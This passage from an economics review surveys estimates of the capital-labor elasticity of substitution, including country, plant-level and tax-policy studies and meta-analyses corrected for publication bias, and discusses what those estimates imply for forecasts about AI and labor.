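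With income shares held at their averages, elasticities of 0.57 and 1.46 fit the data equally well, much as Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez's work would suggest. The two can be told apart only by using differences in income shares across industries and years, and the elasticity below 1 then fits better. Young's two best-fitting models give 0.43 and 0.47. He calls the assumption about shocks "heroic", and his own tests suggest that neither model is exactly right. Still, he gets nearly the same estimate as Chirinko and Mallick using a very different method.

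The low estimate implies that the productivity of capital fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percent a year in the same two models, while that of labor rose by 1.6 to 1.7 percent. This seems strange for decades that brought the internet and industrial robots. To avoid this result, the elasticity would have to be above 1.38 for the whole period, or above 1.72 for the years since 2004. For poor measurement of output to explain the fall in capital productivity with σ at 0.5, true productivity growth since 2004 would have to be 1.2 percent a year instead of the measured 0.3 percent, which Young considers implausible.

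The task model offers a better explanation. When machines take over tasks from workers, the same amount of capital has to cover more tasks. If the cross-task elasticity is below 1, B then falls and A rises, even if no machine has become worse at any task. Young finds that the two productivities tend to trade off against each other in the long run, as this explanation predicts. Jones and Tonetti confirm the decline in measured capital productivity using value added instead of gross output.

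Young's models give different estimates of how much this process contributed to growth. In the best-fitting model, the trade-off between the productivities accounts for a sixth to a third of total productivity growth, while in the second-best-fitting model it can account for all of that growth.

The falling productivity of capital matters as much as σ for forecasts about AI. Young's results suggest that past technical change lowered labor's share by more than capital accumulation raised it, even with σ at about 0.45.

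### Cheaper investment goods across countries

The best-known estimate above 1 comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). They compare long-run trends across countries in capital's share of income and in the price of investment goods, such as machinery and computers. The relevant formula is

capital's share = (user cost / B)^(1−σ)

with the user cost measured relative to the price of output. If the user cost falls by 10 percent and B stays the same, a capital share of 35 percent rises to about 36 percent at σ = 1.25 but falls to about 33 percent at σ = 0.5. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that capital's share rose more where investment goods became cheaper faster, and estimated σ at about 1.25.

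Raval argues that an advantage of this approach is that differences in trends between countries may capture long-run substitution better than yearly fluctuations do. But the estimate is reliable only if capital productivity grew at the same rate in every country, or if differences in its growth were unrelated to the price of investment goods. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate was above 1 whether they assumed that technical change raises only the productivity of labor or that it raises the productivity of labor and capital equally. Grossman and Oberfield reply that many proposed explanations for labor's falling share involve technical change that fits neither assumption. Automation in the task model, for example, lowers B and raises A.

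Glover and Short (2020) raised a different objection, that the cost of using a machine depends on the real interest rate as well as the machine's price. In standard growth models, the interest rate moves with consumption growth, which differs between countries. Grossman and Oberfield report that Glover and Short estimated σ at slightly below 1 after adjusting for the interest rate or selecting the data differently. This removes the evidence that capital and labor are gross substitutes, but it doesn't bring the estimate close to 0.4.

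Two other problems could affect both estimates. Cheaper capital may encourage people to get more education, and if educated workers and machines are complements, the extra education raises capital's share too. If a regression leaves out education, its estimate of σ includes this effect and is too high. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that this may partly explain why both cross-country estimates are higher than estimates from factories. Raval adds that most countries import nearly all their capital goods, so freer trade may have lowered the prices of those goods, and freer trade can also change capital's share in other ways.

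Some estimates from cross-country data are low. Mallick (2012) estimated σ separately for 90 countries, and Chirinko and Mallick report that the results varied widely around an average of about 0.30.

Besides the 1.25 estimate, two other studies point to an elasticity above 1. Hubmer (2020) found that capital's share rose more in industries that rely heavily on equipment, which fell in price faster than buildings did, and concluded that the average industry elasticity is above 1. Grossman and Oberfield accept this conclusion only if equipment and buildings substitute for labor in the same way. If equipment replaces less educated workers but complements educated ones, the comparison may show little about substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Jerbashian uses EU KLEMS, an international industry database, to estimate separate elasticities for several kinds of capital, including information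 technology and intellectual property. The implied elasticity between labor and all capital is above 1, and rose from 1996 to 2008 before declining. Estimates that separate types of capital may therefore be higher than those that treat capital as a single input, especially where software and computers are involved.

### Piketty's elasticity

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) put the elasticity at 1.3 to 1.6. Piketty inferred this range from the ratio of capital to national income and capital's share of that income. In France, Germany, Britain and the United States, both fell between the early twentieth century and 1950 and rose between 1980 and 2010. If capital's share rises as capital becomes more abundant, and technology does not cause the rise, the elasticity must be above 1. Raval estimated 1.34 from a regression on the same data.

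Piketty used the range to predict that slower economic growth will increase the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In his model, the ratio of capital to income eventually equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. With a net saving rate of 12 percent, if growth falls from 3 to 1 percent a year, the ratio triples from 4 to 12. At σ = 1.5, this tripling cuts the return on capital by about half, so a capital share of 30 percent rises to 43 percent. At σ = 0.5, the same tripling cuts the return to a ninth, and the share falls to 10 percent.

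One criticism of Piketty's figures is that they are net of depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out capital, while most published estimates are gross. Suppose a machine returns 10 percent a year before depreciation of 5 percent. If its gross return falls to 9 percent, a decline of a tenth, its net return falls from 5 to 4 percent, a decline of a fifth. The same increase in capital therefore goes with a proportionally larger fall in the net return, so the net elasticity is lower than the gross one.

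Matthew Rognlie showed that the net and gross elasticities differ by a factor equal to the ratio of the net capital share to the gross capital share. Raval uses this result to convert Piketty's range to a gross elasticity of 1.7 to 2.1, even further above most other estimates. The result also means that a gross elasticity above 1 isn't enough for capital accumulation to raise capital's share of net income. Chirinko and Mallick calculate that in the US corporate sector in 2013, it would have had to exceed 1.68. Even Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 would therefore imply that accumulation lowers capital's net share.

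Critics also question whether Piketty's series measures the kind of capital that belongs in a production function. It includes houses and land, and it values all assets at market prices. Semieniuk (2016), in *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution*, points out that US house prices rose and collapsed around 2008 without directly changing the equipment firms had. Land prices can also change without any change in the amount of land, because the price of land is roughly its yearly rent divided by the rate of return. If the rate of return falls from 6 to 5 percent, land becomes 20 percent more expensive. Such price changes make capital appear to respond strongly to a small change in its return, which inflates the estimate of σ.

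When Raval excludes capital gains from Piketty's series, the U-shaped pattern in the ratio of capital to income disappears in all four countries. The ratio instead rises in the three European countries between 1910 and 1950, and falls in Britain and the United States between 1980 and 2010. Rognlie and others have traced much of the recent increase in Piketty's ratio to housing. Semieniuk finds little or no upward trend in eight rich countries after removing real estate and foreign assets, and his estimates cast doubt on a σ above 1 even with Piketty's definition of capital.

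Piketty and his co-author Gabriel Zucman defend the broad definition by arguing that housing makes up about half of national wealth and that businesses use some of that housing. They also describe their discussion of production functions as exploratory. But the inference depends on the assumption that capital's productivity did not change in step with the amount of capital. Antràs and Young both estimate that capital's productivity fell substantially, so the evidence for Piketty's range is weak even apart from housing.

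Piketty also argues that σ may be higher in the future than in the past, because a more diverse economy offers more uses for capital. Chirinko and Mallick's results give this some support. Their estimates average 0.86 for construction, trade, finance and other services, and they find that shifts of capital between industries have raised the overall average since 1980. *Directed technological change, factor adjustment, and GDP* (Feder and Antonelli, 2026), a study of 32 OECD countries, also allows the production function to change over time.

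## Estimates from factories and firms

In national data, wages and technology change together, so the same figures can fit many values of σ. Data on individual factories help separate the two, because a single plant has little influence on wages in its area, which also depend on the climate and on what other employers pay. Suppose two plants in the same industry can buy the same machines at the same price, but one must pay 10 percent more for labor. If that plant uses more machines per worker, it is probably responding to the higher wage.

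### Local wages and US factories

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used this idea to estimate the capital-labor elasticity of US manufacturing. They started from Raval's separate work on substitution within individual plants. The data come from the 1987 to 2007 rounds of the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. The local wage is the average for a commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labor market, adjusted for education, experience and demographics. Wage gaps between these areas last a long time, and local wages in 1990 and 2000 have a correlation of 0.93. Plants have therefore had years to adapt, so the estimates should reflect long-run substitution.

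The regression compares plants in the same industry and year:

log(capital cost / labor cost) = (σ − 1) × log(local wage) + controls

At σ = 0.4, a plant that pays 10 percent higher wages spends about 6 percent less on capital per dollar of labor costs. Estimates of σ for all manufacturing plants range from 0.29 to 0.47, depending on the year. Estimates for individual industries in 1987 mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

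As in comparisons between countries, the estimate is biased toward 1 if wages are higher in some places because workers there are better in ways the data don't record. The true value would then be even lower than 0.4. To check for this bias, Oberfield and Raval used only the differences in wages that they could trace to one of three causes:

- National growth in industries outside manufacturing, which raises wages most in areas where those industries are already large.
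- Changes in the number and pay of well-paid jobs outside manufacturing, which give local workers better alternatives to factory work.
- Climate and landscape, because people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant.

Growing local industries might also buy more from local factories, but climate doesn't have this problem. All three give similar elasticities, between about 0.3 and 0.6.

Other comparisons give a slightly wider range. Comparing only plants of the same firm raises the estimate to between 0.55 and 0.66, though company-wide pay scales may bias it toward 1. Following the same plants over time gives 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Raval also cites two studies, one of listed US firms and one of UK firms, that use changes in the cost of capital instead of wages. Both found an elasticity of 0.4.

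In the task model, the cross-task elasticity can be no higher than the capital-labor elasticity, so these estimates are also evidence about weak links. They are more relevant to the tasks within one product than a national estimate is, because a national estimate also includes shifts between products. A plant elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 is compatible with the cross-task value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, but a much higher value would be hard to reconcile with it.

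### How sales shift between plants

The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher than the elasticity inside a plant. When wages rise, plants that rely on labor have to raise their prices more than plants that rely on machines, and some customers switch to the plants that rely on machines. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even if no firm can change its mix of machines and workers, the economy as a whole can behave as if σ were 1.

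In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

aggregate elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which a plant's sales volume falls when its price rises by 1 percent relative to its competitors' prices. The weight χ (chi) measures how much capital intensity varies between plants:

χ = Σ θᵢ (αᵢ − α)² / [α(1 − α)]

Here αᵢ is capital's share of what plant i spends on capital and labor, α is the same share for all plants together, and θᵢ is plant i's share of total spending. χ is 0 if every plant has the same capital share, and 1 if some plants use only capital and the others only labor.

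With a plant elasticity of 0.4, a demand elasticity of 3.5 and a χ of 0.1, the aggregate elasticity is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.5, or 0.71. About half of that comes from customers who switch between plants.

Two equally large plants with capital shares of 20 and 50 percent have a χ of about 0.1. Suppose neither can change its methods. A 10 percent wage rise increases costs by 8 percent at the first plant and 5 percent at the second. If both pass this on to customers, sales at the second plant rise by about 10 percent relative to the first, and capital per worker at the two plants combined rises by about 3 percent. An economy can therefore replace labor with capital even when no firm changes its methods. Workers at the first plant lose their jobs because the plant loses customers, without any machine taking over their tasks.

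The next table keeps the plant elasticity at 0.4 and the demand elasticity at 3.5, and changes only how different the two plants are.

| Capital shares of the two plants | χ | Aggregate elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 35% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 20% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10% and 60% | 0.27 | 1.25 |
| 0% and 70% | 0.54 | 2.07 |

Capital and labor can thus be gross substitutes in the economy even if they are strong complements in every plant. This may already be roughly true in poorer countries, where modern factories compete with workshops that have little equipment. Raval reports an aggregate elasticity of 1.1 for Indian manufacturing, using US elasticities for plants and demand but India's wider differences in capital intensity between plants.

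AI could have a similar effect if some firms operated with very few people while their competitors kept their staff. US manufacturing has been far from that point. Oberfield and Raval find that χ averaged 0.1 in 1987 and was no higher than 0.2 in any industry. For χ to reach 0.2, the ratio of capital to labor costs would have to vary more than three times as much between plants.

Their full estimate also allows for materials, which make up about half of costs and so reduce the effect of wages on prices. They infer the elasticity of demand from profit margins. For example, a plant that charges 1.4 times its costs faces a demand elasticity of 3.5. In 1987 the industry averages ranged from 3 to 7. The adjustment for materials replaces the demand elasticity in the formula with a figure that averaged 2.9. With this adjustment, the average industry has a capital-labor elasticity of 0.68. Adding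 shifts between industries brings the figure for all of manufacturing to 0.72.

By 2007, the elasticity of substitution in US manufacturing had fallen to 0.54. About half of the decline came from a lower elasticity of demand, and the plant-level elasticity of substitution also fell during the 1990s. The US manufacturing evidence from these years therefore does not support Piketty's suggestion that σ rises as economies develop.

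Oberfield and Raval estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7. This range depends on their model of competition as well as on the data. Grossman and Oberfield acknowledge that the approach relies more on model structure than other approaches do, but they add that the choice of model matters little as long as capital shares are similar across plants, as they are in US manufacturing. The method would be less reliable in a country or period where capital shares differ more.

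*Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) also provides direct evidence that higher wages shift business between firms. It finds that minimum wage increases reduced labor's share of income by moving activity toward larger firms with more capital per worker. But a minimum wage is hardest on small firms with many low-paid workers, so the result may not apply to a general rise in wages.

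### Tax breaks for equipment

Tax rules can make machines cheaper without any change in technology. US companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income over several years. In most years since the early 2000s, a rule called bonus depreciation has let them deduct much of that cost immediately. The rule is worth most to industries that would otherwise have to deduct their equipment over many years.

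Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, compared the third of manufacturing plants that benefited most with all other plants. By 2011, the first group had increased its capital by 7.8 percent and its employment by 9.5 percent relative to the rest. The number of production workers rose even more, by 11.5 percent. Average pay did not rise.

Cheaper equipment reduced the plants' costs, so they produced more and used about 10 percent more of every input. Curtis and colleagues attribute 90 percent of the increase in production jobs to this growth. From the remaining changes, they estimate an elasticity of 0.73 between capital and non-production workers and −0.44 between capital and production workers. The elasticity can be negative because their definition allows for more than two inputs. A negative value means cheaper machines lead a plant to use more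 production workers even if its output stays the same.

The growth effect can protect jobs even when σ is not low. If capital and labor are the only inputs, cheaper machines increase a firm's employment whenever the elasticity of demand for its product is higher than its capital-labor elasticity. A firm with a demand elasticity of 3.5 and a capital-labor elasticity of 0.4 therefore hires more workers. But many of its new customers come from other firms, so not all firms can grow this way at once. Oberfield and Raval estimate that the elasticity of demand between broad manufacturing industries is about 1. If a whole industry gets cheaper machines, its employment then rises only if its capital-labor elasticity is below 1. The job gains at plants with the largest tax breaks are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if every firm adopted AI.

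Three of the same economists, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), found a less favorable pattern across entire counties in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*. They measured how many of each county's employees worked in the industries that gained most from the rule. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure increased employment by an average of 1.9 percent between 2002 and 2012. Job growth stopped after about 2005, but the stock of equipment kept growing. Garrett and colleagues found no substitution at first, but by 2010 a 1 percent fall in the relative cost of capital was raising capital per worker by more than 1 percent, which implies an elasticity above 1.

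The two studies cover different parts of the economy, which may explain some of the gap. In the county study, hotels and restaurants make up a third of employment in the industries that gained most, and retail and health care are also important. County figures also include jobs that move between firms and industries. If substitution in services builds up over a decade, estimates from manufacturing plants would miss it.

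### The shale boom

Between 2003 and 2017, new drilling techniques opened up oil and gas trapped in shale rock, and drilling spread quickly in the counties above it. Hernandez Martinez (2024), in *Capital-Skill Complementarity in Manufacturing*, used the boom to study what manufacturers do when less educated workers become more expensive. Mining, construction and transport companies wanted workers without a college degree, and the earnings gap between these workers and college graduates shrank by more than 2 percent outside manufacturing in a typical drilling county. Local officials may allow drilling because their economy is weak, so he predicted the number of wells from each county's geology and the national spread of the techniques.

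A typical increase in drilling reduced manufacturing employment by almost 8 percent, compared with counties where total employment grew at a similar rate. Nearly all of the decline was among workers without a degree. Manufacturers clearly seem to have replaced workers with machines, since their capital spending rose by about 26 percent while the value they added to their products hardly changed.

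It doesn't provide a value for σ, however, because the data cover only how much manufacturers spent on new equipment each year, and a 26 percent rise in that spending may add only a few percent to the total stock of equipment. The job losses also depend on the comparison with counties that had similar employment growth. Without that adjustment, there is no clear change in manufacturing employment, although capital spending still rises.

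The finding is hard to reconcile with the plants that hired more production workers when equipment became cheaper. Evidence from Europe is also mixed. *Capital-Skill Complementarity in Firms and in the Aggregate Economy* finds that French firms shift toward skilled workers when their equipment becomes cheaper. Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026), in *Integrators*, cite several other studies in which firms that invest hire more people but keep the same mix of skills. They suggest that the experts who get new machinery working often work for other firms, so studies of the investing firms would miss them. Research on firms is therefore better evidence of how far capital replaces labor in general than of which workers it replaces.

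### What comparisons between plants leave out

Plants in high-wage and low-wage areas can choose from the same machines. If high wages encourage an engineer to invent a better one, factories everywhere can buy it, so a comparison between areas will not show the invention's effect. In a model where inventors respond to wages and the cost of capital, Oberfield and Raval find that including such inventions would move the long-run elasticity closer to 1 but not above it. This result does not cover inventions that arise for other reasons, such as a breakthrough in AI research.

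Estimates based on existing plants also can't reflect types of firm that don't exist anywhere yet, such as an accounting company run almost entirely by AI. The comparison does capture some entry and exit, because high-wage areas attract plants with more machinery and lose plants with less. Oberfield and Raval calculate that this makes their main estimate slightly too high, and that the true value for manufacturing lies between about 0.35 and 0.65.

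The plant data also do not cover offices, shops or hospitals. Chirinko and Mallick's average estimate for a group of mostly service industries was about twice the typical plant estimate for manufacturing. Without wage comparisons for individual service firms, it is unclear how much of that difference is due to easier substitution and how much to the method.

Even within manufacturing, the relationship between machines and workers has changed before. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, used waves of immigration to US counties between 1860 and 1930 to study how factories responded to changes in local workers' skills. At first, capital was a stronger complement to illiterate workers than to literate ones, but around 1890 the relationship began to shift in favor of literate workers. Even an accurate estimate from 1880 would have been a poor guide to factories a generation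 later.

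## What meta-analyses find when the estimates are pooled

Economists have published thousands of estimates of the capital-labor elasticity (σ), and a forecaster can find support among them for almost any value from 0 to 1.5. A meta-analysis pools such estimates to find a typical value and explain why they differ. In the largest one, the simple average is 0.9, but the preferred value is 0.3. The ceiling on output from capital accumulation alone is far higher at 0.9 than at 0.3.

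*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) gathers 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. It records each estimate's standard error, which measures how much it could vary by chance, and up to 71 features of the data, the method and the publication. About three quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, 21 percent are above 1, and 4 percent are negative. The mean is 0.9 if every study counts equally and 0.8 if every estimate does.

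### How publication bias raises the average

When capital and labor are the only inputs, a negative elasticity makes no economic sense. A researcher who finds one will reasonably suspect the data or the method and try something else. Chance also produces estimates that are much too high, but the researcher has no similar reason to doubt those, because a σ of 1.2 looks plausible. If the low errors stay unpublished and the high ones are published, the average published estimate is too high. Gechert and colleagues note that a sensible choice in each study can therefore distort the literature as a whole.

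Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and nobody reports a negative estimate. Studies with a standard error of 0.1 would almost never get one, so their published estimates would average 0.5. With a standard error of 0.5, about 16 percent of estimates would be negative, and the published ones would average 0.64. With a standard error of 1, nearly a third would be negative, and the published ones would average about 1. The noisiest studies would then seem to confirm the Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1, twice the true value.

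This pattern provides a test. If researchers reported everything, large estimates would be no more common than small ones among imprecise studies. Gechert and colleagues fit the line

published estimate = corrected mean + bias × standard error

The corrected mean is the estimate the regression line predicts for a study with no sampling error. It is 0.49, with a bias coefficient of 0.88. Four other versions of the regression give corrected means between 0.48 and 0.54, and four methods that do not assume a straight line give means between 0.43 and 0.55. According to one of those four methods, positive estimates are about six times as likely as negative ones to be published.

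Researchers also seem to favor results that pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without this preference, about as many estimates should fall just above the threshold as just below it, but Gechert and colleagues count 30 above and 9 below. They also find signs of a preference for results consistent with σ = 1, though that comparison uses at most a dozen estimates.

Large estimates and large standard errors could also go together without publication bias, if some methods are both less precise and better at capturing substitution. To check this, Gechert and colleagues used only the part of the standard error that sample size explains, since small samples are noisy with any method. The corrected mean dropped to 0.28. The check is imperfect because sample size also differs between methods. For example, studies of firms tend to have far more observations than studies of countries.

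They also tried the test on artificial data with an average σ of 0.53. After they discarded 80 percent of the estimates that were negative or statistically insignificant, the average rose to 0.74, and the test corrected it to 0.52. The evidence for publication bias is therefore strong, although the size of the correction is less certain.

### How method choices explain the rest

The corrected mean of 0.5 still includes estimates from every method, even poor ones. To find out which research choices affect the estimates, Gechert and colleagues related them to 50 features of the studies. Nobody knows in advance which features belong in the regression, and there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations, so they used model averaging. This method runs a very large number of regressions with different combinations of features and averages the results, giving more weight to the combinations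 that explain the data best. A feature that matters only in a few regressions that explain the data poorly ends up with an estimated effect close to zero.

| Feature of the study | Effect on the estimate of σ |
|---|---|
| Uses wages and output per worker, but no information on the cost of capital | +0.28 |
| Replaces the CES function with a linear approximation | +0.24 |
| Compares industries instead of countries or states | −0.19 |
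| Normalizes the production function | −0.28 |
| Measures short-run substitution | −0.38 |
| Measures output and capital net of depreciation | −0.38 |

The first row concerns what economists call first-order conditions, the rules a firm follows to maximize profit. The rule for labor gives the equation that Arrow and his co-authors used in 1961. The matching equation for capital is

output per unit of capital = (user cost)^σ × B^(1−σ)

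where B is the productivity of capital. In theory the two equations should give the same σ, but estimates from the labor equation are about twice as high on average. Studies that use both equations together get results close to those from the capital equation alone. Gechert and colleagues conclude that ignoring the capital equation inflates σ.

Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, report that earlier researchers explained the gap differently. A firm can choose among many designs before it buys a machine, but afterwards it can hardly change how many workers the machine needs, so the capital stock responds slowly to prices. If this is the main reason for the gap, the capital equation may understate long-run substitution, and the case for preferring it is weaker.

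The third row is consistent with the bias toward 1 that arises when countries with higher wages also have more productive workers. Comparing industries avoids some of this bias, but it can miss substitution that occurs when demand shifts from one industry to another.

About 45 percent of the estimates compare countries or states, and 37 percent use only a labor equation. Multiplying each share by the effect of that choice gives roughly how much the choice adds to the average estimate.

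| Step | Mean σ after the step | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, with every study counted equally | 0.9 | |
| Correct for publication bias | 0.5 | about two thirds |
| Use differences between industries instead of countries | about 0.4 | about a sixth |
| Include the capital equation | 0.3 | about a sixth |

The share of the fall that publication bias explains depends partly on the order of the steps. When all the features enter the regression together, the coefficient on the standard error drops from 0.88 to 0.61, so some of the apparent publication bias may reflect method choices. Gechert and colleagues say only that publication bias explains at least half of the fall.

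### How far the result depends on best practice

Gechert and colleagues also calculate the elasticity an ideal study would find, given the patterns in the data. This study uses many recent observations, estimates the production function together with the equations for capital and labor, is highly cited and appears in a leading journal. The result is again 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. They acknowledge that other economists would define best practice differently, and they recalculate the result after changing one choice at a time.

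| Change to the ideal study | σ | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.60 |
| Compares countries instead of industries | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Uses quarterly data | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| Uses only time series | 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.60 |
| Leaves out the production function | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

All of these intervals stay below 1, but Gechert and colleagues' conclusion that σ = 1 is indefensible whatever a reader's preferences is too strong, because their table changes only one choice at a time. One choice is whether to normalize, meaning to measure output, capital and labor relative to a baseline such as their sample averages. Without normalization, simulated estimates tend toward 1. A reader who preferred estimates that compare countries, use only the labor equation and skip normalization could add up the effects and arrive at 1 or slightly more.

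There are good reasons to distrust that combination, which is close to the 1961 approach. But rejecting σ = 1 then depends partly on a judgment about methods, and choosing 0.3 over 0.5 depends entirely on that judgment. For a reader with no view on methods, 0.5 is the better summary of this literature.

### Two other reviews of the evidence

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the United States and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Chirinko (2008), in *σ*, reviewed a smaller set of studies without a formal meta-analysis and judged that most of the evidence points to a value between 0.40 and 0.60. Like Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, he rejected an elasticity of 1.

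| Review | Evidence | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, all methods | 121 studies, many countries | 0.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | The same studies | 0.3 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 77 studies, United States | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Chirinko | Selected studies, mostly US and UK | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Publication bias probably explains part of the difference between the two meta-analyses. Gechert and colleagues write that they were the first to address it in this literature, and their mean before correcting for it is close to the upper end of Knoblach and colleagues' range. Chirinko did not correct for it either, but he focused on the capital equation, which tends to give lower values.

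The two meta-analyses also disagree about why estimates vary. Knoblach and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how researchers model technical change, which fits Antràs's finding that allowing for biased technical change lowers the estimate. Gechert and colleagues find that these modeling choices make little systematic difference. The disagreement matters because Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed that separating σ from biased technical change requires an assumption, and averaging studies will not remove the error if most of them share a mistaken one.

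Chirinko's main concern is that σ describes long-run choices, while the data mostly record short-run ones. His survey shows that estimates for the same set of US firms depend on how this problem is handled, with four versions of the long-run methods giving 0.40, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.75. Gechert and colleagues find almost no difference between long-run estimates that adjust for short-run fluctuations and those that don't, but in Chirinko and Mallick's industry data, leaving those fluctuations in lowered the estimate by 40 to 70 percent. If Chirinko and Mallick's result holds more widely, the pooled means are too low, because about two thirds of the estimates in Gechert and colleagues' data are meant to be long-run but aren't adjusted for short-run fluctuations.

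The differences between the reviews matter a lot for growth. With today's technology, unlimited capital would raise output by about half if σ is 0.5, but about 18-fold if σ is 0.87. None of the reviews supports unlimited growth from capital accumulation alone, but together they don't settle how high the limit on output is.

The three reviews' agreement that σ is below 1 is also weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the reviews draw on many of the same studies, and many of those studies use the same US data.

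### Averaging over different industries, machines and periods

The interval from −0.01 to 0.60 describes uncertainty about a mean, not the range of σ across industries or countries. One of the corrections for publication bias also estimates how much results would vary if every study had unlimited data. It gives a mean of 0.43 and a spread of about 0.5, which implies that even then, roughly one in eight combinations of setting and method would produce a value above 1. Some of that variation comes from flawed methods, but some probably reflects real differences in how easily machines replace workers.

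The studies also cover the economy unevenly. In Gechert and colleagues' data, 62 percent of the estimates are for manufacturing and related industries, and only 3 percent are for services. Gechert and colleagues find no clear difference between sectors, but they could easily have missed one with so few estimates for services, which is a serious gap for forecasts about AI.

Most estimates also treat capital as a single input. Gechert and colleagues find that equipment and information technology replace labor more easily than buildings do. Chirinko's survey includes two studies from 2003 that put the elasticity for investment in computers at 1.59 in the United States and 1.33 in Britain, compared with 0.18 and 0.32 for all investment. Since information technology's share of US income has fallen from its peak around 2000, the elasticity for computers may be lower now. Still, a mean dominated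 by other kinds of capital could understate how readily firms would adopt cheaper software.

The elasticity may also be changing. In *Endogenous Sigma-Augmenting Technological Change*, Kemnitz and Knoblach (2020) re-examined the US estimates and found that they rise by 0.003 to 0.005 for each year that the data are more recent. Gechert and colleagues found a similar trend of 0.004 a year. Over 50 years this adds about 0.2, so a mean over several decades may understate the current value. At that pace, σ would still take about 175 years to rise from 0.3 to 1. Oberfield and Raval found the opposite trend in US factories between 1987 and 2007, so the rise may come from other parts of the economy or from differences between studies.

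A steady trend of this kind also depends on future machines differing from current ones about as much as current ones differ from their predecessors. Gechert and colleagues ended their search in August 2018, and none of the studies they pooled concerns machines capable of general cognitive work. The pooled values show how firms responded when the machines available at the time became cheaper or workers became more expensive. More estimates from the same period would make the mean more precise but could not show how firms would respond to a machine that can do most of an office worker's tasks.

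## Estimates for particular machines, occupations and tasks

An economy-wide capital-labor elasticity (σ) of 0.5 averages over very different pairs of machines and workers. Economists who estimate σ for separate pairs get values from 0.24, for equipment and college graduates, to 2.7, for robots and production workers. AI will affect some workers much more than others, so a forecast depends on which of these pairs AI and those workers resemble.

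### Equipment and education

The pay advantage of US college graduates, known as the skill premium, has grown since 1980 even though graduates have become more plentiful. Many economists attributed this growth to technical change they couldn't observe. In *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000) asked whether the growing stock of ever cheaper equipment could explain the rise instead.

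They use a nested production function, which places one CES function inside another. Equipment E and graduates H form a bundle X, and the bundle then combines with less educated workers U:

X = [ λE^((σ₁−1)/σ₁) + (1−λ)H^((σ₁−1)/σ₁) ]^(σ₁/(σ₁−1))

N = [ μU^((σ₂−1)/σ₂) + (1−μ)X^((σ₂−1)/σ₂) ]^(σ₂/(σ₂−1))

λ and μ are weights. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of N and buildings, in which buildings receive about 12 percent of income. σ₁ is the elasticity between equipment and graduates, and σ₂ is the elasticity between less educated workers and the bundle. With US data from 1963 to 1992, Krusell and colleagues estimated 0.67 for σ₁ and 1.67 for σ₂. Economists call this pattern, in which equipment replaces less educated workers more easily than graduates, capital-skill complementarity.

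If the number of workers of each kind stays the same, the function implies

rise in the skill premium = (1/σ₁ − 1/σ₂) × (equipment's share of the bundle's income) × (rise in equipment)

with both rises in percent. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, use a similar function and put equipment's share of the bundle's income at about a third. At Krusell and colleagues' elasticities, 10 percent more equipment then raises the skill premium by about 3 percent.

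Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2023), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, re-estimated the original model with data through 2019 and found very little change in the elasticities. Their 2021 working paper gives 0.76 and 1.76. Luduvice and Pinheiro, who separate computers from other equipment, find a much wider gap between the two elasticities. The last column of the table applies the formula to each pair of values, with equipment's share set at a third.

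| Study | σ₁ (equipment and graduates) | σ₂ (less educated workers and the bundle) | Rise in the skill premium from 10 percent more equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and colleagues | 0.67 | 1.67 | 3% |
| Ohanian and colleagues | 0.76 | 1.76 | 2% |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | 0.24 | 2.7 | 13% |

The three studies agree on which workers gain more from equipment but not on how much more. Results also differ by industry. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated the model for 53 US industries and found capital-skill complementarity in 44 of them, with elasticities ranging from about 0.2 to values that imply almost perfect substitution.

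Krusell and colleagues concluded in a 1997 version of their paper that observable changes explain nearly all the variation in the skill premium over 30 years. But their model includes no trend in how productive graduates are relative to other workers. If technology favored graduates for reasons unrelated to the amount of equipment, the researchers would wrongly attribute the effect to equipment. This is the problem of biased technical change again, but between two kinds of labor rather than between capital and labor.

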